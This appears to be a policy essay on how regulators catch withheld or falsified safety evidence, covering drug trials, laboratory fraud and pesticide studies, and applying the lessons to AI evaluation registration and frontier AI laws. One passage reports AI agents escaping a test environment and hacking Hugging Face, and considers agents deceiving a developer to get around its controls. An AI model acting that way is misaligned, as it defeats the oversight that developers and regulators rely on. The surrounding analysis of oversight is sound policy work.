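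In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a leading child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) re-examined the drug maker's protocol, internal report and patient data in *Restoring Study 329* and reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
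| Patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour: 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, in the company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, in the 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The first two rows are not in dispute, since Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their figures on depression and those in the company's internal report. Paroxetine beat placebo by 1.6 points, and differences as large as those among the three groups would arise by chance about 20% of the time if no treatment were better than another. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true advantage over placebo between −0.7 and 3.9 points, so the trial was large enough to make the 4-point benefit look unlikely.

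Keller and colleagues got a favourable result by adding outcomes. Their paper included four that were not in the protocol, such as the answer to a single question about depressed mood, and paroxetine did significantly better than placebo only on these four. The company's internal report had compared each of two drugs with placebo on 28 measures, in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. If neither drug worked, five or six of these would be significant on average at the usual 5% threshold. The company said it had chosen the extra outcomes about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the document recording that choice but did not get it.

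The company's protocol also allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if a first test found a significant difference among the three. Statisticians disagree about whether this rule is necessary, but the company had written it into the protocol, and neither the internal report nor the paper mentioned the first test.

The results on harms depended more on how side effects were labelled. The company's staff had coded suicidal behaviour mostly as "emotional lability". The 2001 paper grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under the nervous system. Headaches and dizziness were common in the placebo group, so the grouping hid the difference in psychiatric problems between paroxetine and placebo. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They counted 481 side effects of all kinds on paroxetine, while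 the 2001 paper had reported 265. They also read the original case forms of 93 patients and found that the company's listings had missed 14% of the side effects recorded on those forms for patients taking paroxetine. GSK supplied about 77,000 pages of forms through a remote computer system so slow that only one person could effectively read them. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they read.

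Le Noury and colleagues, who reanalysed the trial, disclosed conflicts of interest of their own. One had testified against GSK for people suing over paroxetine, and lawyers in a class action had paid another to analyse company documents. These conflicts matter little for the depression scores, because anyone who follows the protocol will get the same answer. They matter somewhat more for suicidal behaviour, where the reanalysts conceded that judging a few cases differently would change the count. But in all three versions, the count for paroxetine was at least five times that for placebo.

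The paper did its harm outside the approval system. The FDA never approved paroxetine (Paxil) for adolescents, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the approved group. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning to the paper in September 2025, after a lawyer sued to have it retracted. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

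### How the FDA makes a sponsor's evidence usable

Before a company gives an experimental drug to patients in the United States, it must send its protocol to the FDA, so the agency does not depend on journals to learn about the trial. Reviewers can object to the comparator, the dose or the outcome measure, and for major trials the company can ask for a written agreement on the design.

While the trial runs, the company should not know how it is going. A company that could see the results might stop the trial when they happened to look good. If it checks the data five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the result passes the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug will appear to work about 14% of the time. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who see the results by treatment group while the sponsor doesn't.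 They can recommend stopping if patients are coming to harm or if the answer is already clear. The protocol usually sets the threshold for each look. Under one common rule for five looks, the trial can stop at the first only if chance would produce the result about five times in a million, which leaves a threshold of about 4% for the last. The sponsor generally picks and pays the members, so their independence depends partly on professional habit.

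After the trial, the company submits data on every patient, and the FDA's own statisticians rerun the analysis. They can check that the company used the planned method, try other methods, and see whether the result depends on a few patients or one hospital. European regulators have traditionally worked from the company's tables and didn't start a pilot with raw data until 2022.

Reanalysis is no use if the data are wrong, so inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare patients' records with what the company submitted. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over six years. The agency concentrates on the sites that matter most to an application, so inspections give somewhat more protection than that figure suggests.

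### Nine patients

A recent case shows how a sponsor can get past these checks. ChemoCentryx tested Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, against a steroid in 331 patients. The FDA had told the company in 2016 that it would consider approval only if more patients on Tavneos than on the steroid were in sustained remission after a year. The agency's drug centre described what happened next in a Federal Register notice (2026).

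After checking that the database was complete, the research firm running the trial locked it on November 5, 2019 and revealed who had taken which drug. Three days later the company's chief medical officer received the result, which favoured Tavneos. But chance would produce a difference that large about 10% of the time, and the threshold was 5%. "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," he wrote to the company's head of biostatistics. A check of the data found no errors.

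The two men then searched for patients whom the trial's judges had classed as not in remission but who might count as successes under another reading of the rules. They chose nine, six of them on Tavneos. At their request, a consultant calculated that the trial would succeed if five of those six were reclassified as successes. After that, the nine cases went back to the chair of the committee that judged remission. He did not know who had taken which drug, and he reclassified the five, as expected. The firm locked the database again on November 20, and the figure fell from 10% to 1.3%.

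The chair's blinding gave little protection, because people who knew the treatments had picked his cases. They had also searched for only one kind of mistake, and nobody looked for patients who may have been wrongly counted as in remission. Five of the about 166 patients on the drug moved its remission rate by only three percentage points, but that was enough to change the trial's result.

FDA reviewers came close to discovering the changes in December 2020, when they asked the company for the dates on which it had settled its analysis plan and unblinded the data. The company gave November 20 as the date of the lock and did not mention the earlier one. The agency had received only the altered data, so a reanalysis would have reproduced the company's result. The primary review team recommended against approval for other reasons, but more senior officials approved the drug in October 2021,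 partly because the trial had apparently shown superiority. A form approving changes after the first lock had existed since 2019, but the FDA learned of the affair only after shareholders sued and their expert's report reached the court in May 2025.

Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but said the reclassifications were appropriate. It commissioned the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the cases again, fully blinded. According to RheumNow, 61.4% of patients on Tavneos were in sustained remission after a year, against 52.4% on the steroid, and this difference no longer met the test for superiority. The drug may still be useful, since it did no worse than the steroid. Amgen (2026) maintains that it is a significant improvement over other treatments.

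In April 2026, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Tavneos. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted its paper on the trial in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. The same article reported that the FDA had identified 76 cases of liver injury with evidence of a link to the drug, eight of them involving deaths. The EU revoked the drug's authorisation in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*).

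### Public registration

The FDA always had a private list of trials, and since 2000 anyone has been able to look up many of them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Few companies used it at first. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered at the start, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law required sponsors to register most trials of drugs on the American market and to post the results, normally within a year of finishing.

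The most striking evidence on registration comes from government-funded trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because standard care had also improved and left new treatments less room to do better. But better standard care alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

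Whether a company had shared the cost of these trials made no difference. Academics want successes too, and they depart from their plans. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Restoring STAR\*D* that the main papers from a very influential, publicly funded depression trial did not follow the protocol's analysis, and that earlier reanalyses found lower remission rates than those papers reported. The independent trials in the Cochrane review are therefore not an unbiased baseline, and its ratio of 1.27 may understate the bias in company trials.

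Sponsors have complied poorly with the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and for 41% on time. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff to deal with regulators. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have claimed more than $5 billion in fines by late 2021 but had collected none. They still think the new rules probably did much to make antidepressant trials more transparent, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have had a similar effect.

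### Which powers depend on a plan and a count

Most of these checks work because a trial has a fixed protocol and an outcome that people can count. Le Noury and colleagues could identify four added outcomes only because the company had written down the original eight. The FDA could call the nine reclassifications improper because the trial's rules prohibited changes after the first lock.

| Power | Needs a plan fixed in advance? | Needs a countable outcome? |
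|---|---|---|
| Commenting on the design | No, this is how the regulator helps to fix it | No |
| Stopping a trial at a set threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Rerunning the analysis | Yes, to tell the planned result from a chosen one | Yes |
| Inspecting the original records | No | No, but a clear outcome makes errors easier to see |
| Knowing from a register that a trial exists | No | No |
| Catching a switched outcome | Yes | Mostly |

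Some trial outcomes require more judgment than others. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a patient has died, but they will agree less often on a depression score, and less often still on whether a few days of steroids mean that a patient is not in remission. In both Study 329 and the Tavneos trial, much of the trouble came from outcomes that required judgment to classify.

An AI regulator could set up a register of tests and inspect original records without waiting for the science of evaluation to mature. Rerunning a developer's analysis would be less informative than rerunning a drug maker's, because AI developers often revise their tests between models, as Anthropic did with its virology questions, and may not say in advance what result would count as a failure. A regulator could recount a score on a fixed set of questions, but there is no equivalent of patient-level data for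 checking a company's claim that its list of possible threats is sufficient.

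## How are withheld or falsified studies found?

A regulator that receives a safety study has to consider whether the work was done as described and whether the company withheld other studies. Makers of pesticides, food ingredients and generic medicines often hire contract laboratories to run their tests. Over the past fifty years, regulators have introduced rules on laboratory records, which make studies harder to falsify, and study registers, which make them harder to hide. Even so, lawsuits and informants exposed many of the worst cases.

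### Industrial Bio-Test

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private laboratory in the United States. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, by Rosner and Markowitz, reports that IBT had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories.

In 1976 FDA inspectors visited IBT and found that its reports on pesticides did not match its raw data. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), a background note by one of IBT's clients, describes the inspection as routine. Investigators later learned that mice in some trials had regularly drowned in their feeding troughs and then rotted in the cages. The staff's abbreviation for them, TBD/TDA, stood for "too badly decomposed", according to Truthout. Nobody can examine a decomposed animal's organs for tumours, so a complete set of results from such a trial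 should have looked suspicious.

The EPA ordered an audit of every IBT study behind a pesticide registration. A widely repeated tally is that 618 of the 867 audited studies, or 71%, were invalid, while Exposed by CMD, an advocacy site, quotes a meeting transcript in which the EPA accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid. Either way, a report from IBT was close to worthless as evidence, because a regulator couldn't tell without an audit which studies, if any, were sound.

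Many of the pesticides needed lengthy retesting, and Monsanto says it repeated all the studies on its herbicide Roundup. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of fraud, according to the EPA. One had come to IBT from Monsanto and later returned there. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* recounts that the FDA also surveyed other laboratories and found similar problems.

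### What good laboratory practice checks

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which took effect in June 1979. The EPA adopted similar rules in 1983 and revised them in *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989). Each study needs a written protocol and a named director. Staff must record data as they collect it, sign and date the entries, calibrate their instruments and keep the raw records. A separate quality assurance unit checks the work, and the laboratory keeps a master list of all its studies.

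An inspector can pick a number in a report, such as the liver weight of one rat, and trace it back to the original entry, the person who made it and the scale they used. Fraud is still possible, but someone has to forge a set of records that agree with each other. In the 1990s Craven Laboratories, in Texas, falsified pesticide tests despite rules requiring such records.

Compliance with GLP does not show that a study addressed the right question. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes an example. Earlier studies of the fungicide fenamidone had found effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked Bayer for a study of brain development in the same strain, but Bayer submitted one in a different strain. A GLP inspector would have checked that the laboratory recorded the strain correctly,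 so the study could have passed. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, argues more generally that GLP does not guarantee scientific quality. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) seems to agree, since a project it described in December 2024 assessed scientific reliability separately from compliance with GLP.

The rules also depend on inspections. From 2009 to 2013, the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories a year, according to the Government Accountability Office. At that pace, it would take 18 to 27 years to inspect every laboratory once.

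EFSA became stricter in 2025, telling companies applying to sell genetically modified crops that their laboratories needed GLP certification for the relevant area of expertise. The industry association CropLife Europe objected in *Verification of GLP status of facilities conducting GMO studies* (2025) that there was no transition period and that applicants could not control how American and European authorities monitor laboratories. The complaint about timing is fair, but the differences in monitoring also mean that the same GLP label can stand for different amounts of checking.

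### Synapse and the generic medicines

To get a generic medicine approved, a company usually gives its version and the original to a few dozen volunteers and shows that similar amounts of the drug reach the blood at a similar rate. It does not repeat the original trials, so a single small study can support the whole approval. One contractor may run such studies for many companies.

An inspection of one of these contractors, Synapse Labs in Pune, India, found irregularities in its study data and weaknesses in the computer systems that handled them. The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for companies in the EU, and in December 2023 it recommended suspending all those without adequate evidence from elsewhere. It confirmed the recommendation in March 2024 after some companies asked for a re-examination. Countries could delay a suspension for up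 to two years if patients depended on the medicine.

In June 2024 the FDA told companies to repeat their Synapse studies at other laboratories. In the meantime it kept the medicines approved but changed their rating, so pharmacists could no longer automatically substitute them for the original.

Neither agency had evidence that the medicines were harming anyone. They rejected the studies without concluding that the products were bad, which is the right way to treat a report that would have looked the same whether the product was good or bad. The European response was tougher, but it risked shortages. Because so many products relied on one contractor, regulators had little choice but to keep some medicines on sale without reliable evidence.

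Statisticians, as well as inspectors, can spot invented data. Volunteers in a drug trial absorb the drug differently, so statisticians look for pairs of volunteers whose recorded blood levels of the drug rise and fall almost identically hour by hour. This works well for detecting copied data, but poorly if someone has added realistic noise.

### Nine studies missing from the European files

Even a perfect laboratory inspection doesn't help if the company withholds the finished study. Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that a 2001 study of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate had never reached the EU authorities, although it showed an effect on the movement of young rats. They then looked for more cases.

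Mie and Rudén chose studies of developmental neurotoxicity, in which laboratories give a pesticide to pregnant rats and examine the brains and behaviour of the offspring. The United States often required these studies. The EU usually did not, but its law required companies to report the studies they had conducted or justify leaving them out. They collected full-scale studies that companies had submitted to the EPA and compared them with the companies' most recent applications in the EU.

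The researchers could make the comparison for 35 studies. The EU applications included 26 and left out nine, or 26%, without any justification the researchers could find. Bayer had sponsored three of the nine, Syngenta three, and the Japanese companies Nissan Chemical and ISK one each. The ninth study's sponsor was unknown. EU or national authorities had found four of the missing studies themselves, and the researchers had alerted EFSA to the other five. By then the studies were between about 11 and 21 years old.

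Three of the nine studies affected regulatory decisions once authorities read them. The study of the insecticide abamectin became the basis for lower exposure limits, another study contributed to the EU's refusal to renew its approval of ethoprophos, and the third contributed to a hazard classification for pymetrozine. Four more could affect limits or classifications. One made no difference, and there was too little information to judge the last.

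The companies denied breaking the rules. In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer argued that its studies could not have changed the assessment. It said two of them were unfinished when it first applied, and that it had passed all its studies to the buyer when it sold the two products concerned in 2010. It also said it had told EU authorities that the third study existed. Syngenta told the European Parliament in July 2023 that its studies were not mandatory and provided no new information, according to VAN's *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023). In replies included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, ISK said it had submitted its study in 2020 and had not needed to do so earlier, and Nissan Chemical said it had submitted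 its own in February 2023.

Bayer's point about timing has some merit. The buyer, AMVAC, submitted the later applications for those two products, and Mie and Rudén concede that they could not tell whether a sponsor had failed to pass on a study or an applicant had failed to submit it. Syngenta's argument is much weaker, because the EU eventually based its limits for abamectin on the studies that supposedly contained nothing new.

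At the hearing, Claire Bury, a European Commission official, said the omissions breached the companies' legal obligations, and EFSA's director called them "unethical". Bury also said that none of the studies would have been a "decisive factor" in regulatory decisions. That may be true of decisions to approve a pesticide, but a lower exposure limit matters too. Only member states can impose penalties, and VAN reported that none was known to have done so. In the United States, by contrast, GSK paid a criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for failing to give the FDA safety data on a diabetes drug.

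The 26% is not an estimate of how often companies withhold studies in general. The figure could be too low, because the method can't find a study that a company withheld from both US and EU regulators. Companies may also be more likely to leave out a type of study that the EU does not require, in which case 26% would be too high for other tests.

### The EU's notification law

The EU had already changed the rules for new studies with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since March 2021. The regulation adapts the idea of trial registration and adds a second party to report studies.

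When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must tell EFSA the title, scope, laboratory, start date and planned end date. EFSA expects this before the study starts. A laboratory in the EU must send the same details separately and name the company that hired it. Laboratories elsewhere have to do so only if their country has an agreement with the EU. When the application arrives, officials compare it with these notifications.

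| What officials find, without a valid justification | What happens |
|---|---|
| The application relies on a study that nobody notified in advance | It is invalid. If the company notifies the study and reapplies, checks begin six months after that notification |
| A notified study is missing from the application | It is invalid. If the company reapplies with the missing study, checks begin six months after it sends the study |
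| EFSA notices during its assessment that a notified study is missing or incomplete | EFSA's deadline is suspended until six months after it receives all the data |

This deals well with the best-of-five problem. A company must notify each study before starting it and hand over every study it notifies, so it can't run five and submit only the best. It could still run a trial privately in a country without an agreement, learn that its product is harmful, and notify nothing. It could also use private trials to find a test design that is less likely to reveal harm, then notify the official study. For renewals, the law gives some protection against such designs, because EFSA must consult the public on the planned studies and their design before giving its advice.

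In "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results", the European Commission can ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to commission its own studies to verify the evidence. This allows independent replication, but only once officials have a reason to doubt the evidence. They would have no such reason if a file was missing something but showed no sign of a problem.

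Companies and laboratories notified EFSA of 26,473 studies between March 2021 and November 2024 (EFSA, 2024). Over the same period, EFSA received 791 applications for products other than pesticides, of which it counted 602 as valid, and 286 pesticide applications, of which it counted 182 as admissible. The rest include applications still under review, so these figures don't give rejection rates.

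NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023), a guest article, examined the first 19 applications for new kinds of food that EFSA had checked under the law. EFSA had terminated ten of them over notification problems. Those ten applications contained 74 studies that the law covered, and companies had properly notified only five. Most of the flagged tests were routine, such as checks of composition and shelf life. Only one of the ten cases involved a study that the company had notified and then left out, which is the offence the law was mainly designed to catch.

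So at first EFSA was mostly catching poor paperwork. That is partly to be expected with any new register, and companies probably learned quickly. But the same six-month delay is a harsh penalty for sending a form late and a very light one for hiding a study that found brain damage.

The law also doesn't cover studies that began before March 2021. Of the 318 conventional pesticide ingredients approved in the EU when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had first been approved in the previous five years, and companies rarely repeat old studies for a renewal. The researchers suggested that authorities compare the applications with the master lists that GLP laboratories already keep. This seems the most promising way to find old studies that no regulator has seen. Comparing EU files with the EPA's would be even easier, and Rudén called it "low-hanging fruit" in *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data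 from EU* (2023).

### A review with hidden authors

Evidence can also mislead when every study behind it is real. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that the weedkiller glyphosate did not pose a health risk to people at typical exposures. Regulators and researchers cited it for years. In 2017, internal documents obtained by lawyers suing Monsanto, which made glyphosate, showed that the company's employees had helped write the review.

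The journal retracted the review in November 2025, eight years after the evidence became public. Its co-editor-in-chief wrote that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Nestle (2026), the authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the researchers who requested the retraction in July 2025 said they were surprised to be the first to ask.

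Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. The retraction does not show that glyphosate is dangerous, since it does not change the quality of the studies the article reviewed. The EPA said that its new assessment would not rely on the article and that the agency reviews more than 6,000 studies, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

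The hidden authorship still matters because readers took the review for an independent opinion on Monsanto's evidence, when it was largely Monsanto's own. Neither GLP nor a register of studies would have revealed this, because the problem was who wrote the review.

### Which route finds what

| Route | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Time from the first known misconduct to discovery |
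|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reports that do not match the records | Studies at laboratories nobody visits | Unclear for both IBT and Synapse |
| Cross-checking of files | Studies that one authority has and another lacks | Studies that no authority has | About 11 to 21 years for the nine pesticide studies |
| Litigation | Emails and drafts that show what people intended | Cases where nobody sues | About 17 years for the glyphosate review; under six for Tavneos |
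| Whistleblowers | Practices that many employees know about | Secrets among a few people | 34 years for the oldest irregularity at Daihatsu |

Cross-checking takes little effort, and a regulator can do it without suspecting anyone, so the long delays in finding the pesticide studies had more to do with how rarely anyone tried it than with its difficulty. Litigation is the least dependable route because it needs an injured party or an angry shareholder and usually starts after the harm, but it can uncover private messages that no inspector would normally see.

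Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know of a fraud. Suppose each person who knows has a 3% chance of reporting it in any year (an invented figure). The chance that someone reports it within five years is then 78% if ten people know and 26% if two do. Falsifying laboratory tests usually takes several people, while leaving a study out of an application may take only one or two. The Daihatsu case is a reason to distrust this arithmetic, because employees who share a boss and a fear of losing their jobs do not decide independently whether to report.

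Financial rewards can make insiders more likely to report falsified data. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, told the FDA in 2005 that the company was falsifying data. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty only in 2013, eight years later, and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48 million under an American law that rewards informants.

### Registering AI evaluations

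AI developers have no equivalent of the EU's study register or of a GLP laboratory's master list. An outsider reading a system card can't tell how many versions of a test the developer ran, or what it would have counted as a bad result. Several papers propose to fix this by having developers commit to a plan in advance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. At minimum, the developer must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must say whether it registered those interpretations beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. For Anthropic's influence-campaign test, such registration would have let readers check whether the company thought the test too easy before it saw the score.

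*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would have a developer register its test plan before deciding on deployment. The plan would state the kinds of harm the developer will look for, how rare a failure the test should be able to detect, how it will choose test cases and what result will decide whether it deploys. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers an earlier stage and asks whether the people who built a test registered its design before they built it.

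Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals, while a developer may be able to run an evaluation in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution, although it concerns researchers who use language models as tools, not safety tests. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their data, settings and rules for use on models that did not yet exist, and later applied them to six new ones. A frontier developer could likewise register its tests and thresholds before it finishes training a model. It could not know the score at that point, although it would still know a lot from earlier versions.

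Plans also change for good reasons. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), researchers registered their evaluation rules and logged every change, for a total of 147 amendments. A regulator that required this for every run would soon have more entries than it could read. It would do better to ask developers to register only the few tests that decide whether a model is released, and to let them run other tests without registering them.

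A tamper-evident log could help regulators detect altered test records. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later fingerprint could detect the change by comparing that copy with the log. But the log would still appear valid if the developer ran a test and never recorded it.

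By late 2026, no regulator appeared to require advance registration or a tamper-evident log of AI evaluations, and no frontier developer appeared to have adopted either as a general rule. Two of these papers came from researchers who had followed the practice in their own work. Judging by the EU's food law, a stronger version would need notice from someone other than the company. An outside tester could easily give that notice. When a developer runs its own tests, the only other party likely to know is its supplier of computing power, which would see that the developer's machines were busy but wouldn't necessarily know that they were running a safety test.

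## What safety evidence do frontier AI developers hand over?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier AI model. Developers publish some documents about their safety work and file others, and the authorities can respond afterwards. China comes closer to prior approval, since companies there must file public chatbots with the internet regulator, which in practice tests them before launch, though largely for political content.

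### Three laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. The EU has the AI Act and a Code of Practice that sets out steps developers can take to comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's chapter on safety. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the European Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

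| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nearly the same | Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless they get a waiver |
| What they submit | Safety framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Safety framework, model report, incident reports |
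| To whom | The public; summaries and incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; summaries, incidents and ownership go to a new state office | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Outside checks required | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The same | Independent external evaluation, with exceptions |
| Highest penalty for falsehood | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

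SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Its main provision, California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the use of third parties and the security of unreleased models. It lets developers set the thresholds themselves. A framework that described only a very small role for third parties would probably also comply.

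The developer must also publish a report on each model by the time it releases the model, and a system card counts. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer with less revenue can leave this out and need only supply seven pieces of information, such as the release date and supported languages. None of the seven concerns a safety test.

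The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they have to explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it later.

Developers send two kinds of document to the state instead of the public. Every three months, a large developer normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of these incidents while considering the bill, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, some categories now cover only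 events that cause harm.

The narrower definition might not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack does not seem to have injured anyone, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. It would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that an incident does not qualify, the state may never receive a report that would let it challenge the decision.

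California considered much stronger checks than those in SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is a reduced version of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Early drafts of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements by developers that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

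New York similarly scaled back its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's frameworks and model reports as identical to California's, and the penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept some provisions that could matter more over time. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring developers to submit more. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers will pay for the office. A regulator with its own staff and income is more likely to read what it receives than an emergency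 agency with many other jobs. Wiley's lawyers note, however, that the law is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal standard.

### What a false statement costs

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, imposes fines only on large developers, so a smaller company that lied would break the law without being fined under that clause. Other laws against deception could still apply.

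The state's fine is small, even for large developers. Suppose that a false report lets a company release a model a month early, and that the month is worth $1 billion (both figures are invented). Even if the state were certain to discover the violation, the company would pay $1 million, a thousandth of what it gained. Under the EU's rules, a company with $40 billion in yearly sales could pay up to $1.2 billion. At that maximum, lying would lose money on average only if the chance of discovery were above about 83%. The cost of getting caught is probably higher in both places, because a prosecutor might count many violations and customers might leave, though the loss of customers does not depend on these laws.

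Legal protection for employees who report false statements may matter more than the fine. A false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53, so any employee in California who reports one to the authorities is protected from retaliation, and staff who assess risks have additional protection. In the EU, similar protection began in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under European law. Car and drug regulators have often relied on employees' reports to learn what a company left out of its files.

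### What the EU can check

The EU's AI Office receives more safety evidence than California does and has stronger powers to follow up. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access that may include source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that gives misleading information in response to a formal request can face the fine in the table.

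The Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model, as well as the developer's own staff. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release, twice what METR had for Mythos 5.1. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty. Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need new tests and there are few qualified evaluators. But the developer decides first whether an exception applies, and the AI Office may not find out until the model is released.

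Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines cover many events below California's threshold, including serious harm to property or the environment.

### One model report, part by part

Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries at most, so the public cannot read a complete report, but the Code specifies what the reports contain. Suppose a developer files a report on a new model, and an official has no other information about the model.

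The developer begins by describing the model's design, training and expected uses, and the versions it plans to offer. The official can compare the versions with those on the developer's website but has to trust its account of the training. The developer also explains how it intends the model to behave, for example which requests it should refuse. The official can judge whether these intentions are sensible, but not whether the model follows them.

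The developer then justifies releasing the model. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it left and what would make the justification fail. The official can check much of this against the test results in the same file and the developer's framework, which the AI Office also holds. If the framework sets a limit of 0.60 and the model scored 0.65, the official can see without access to the model that the developer has something to explain. It is much harder to tell whether 0.60 was a sensible limit.

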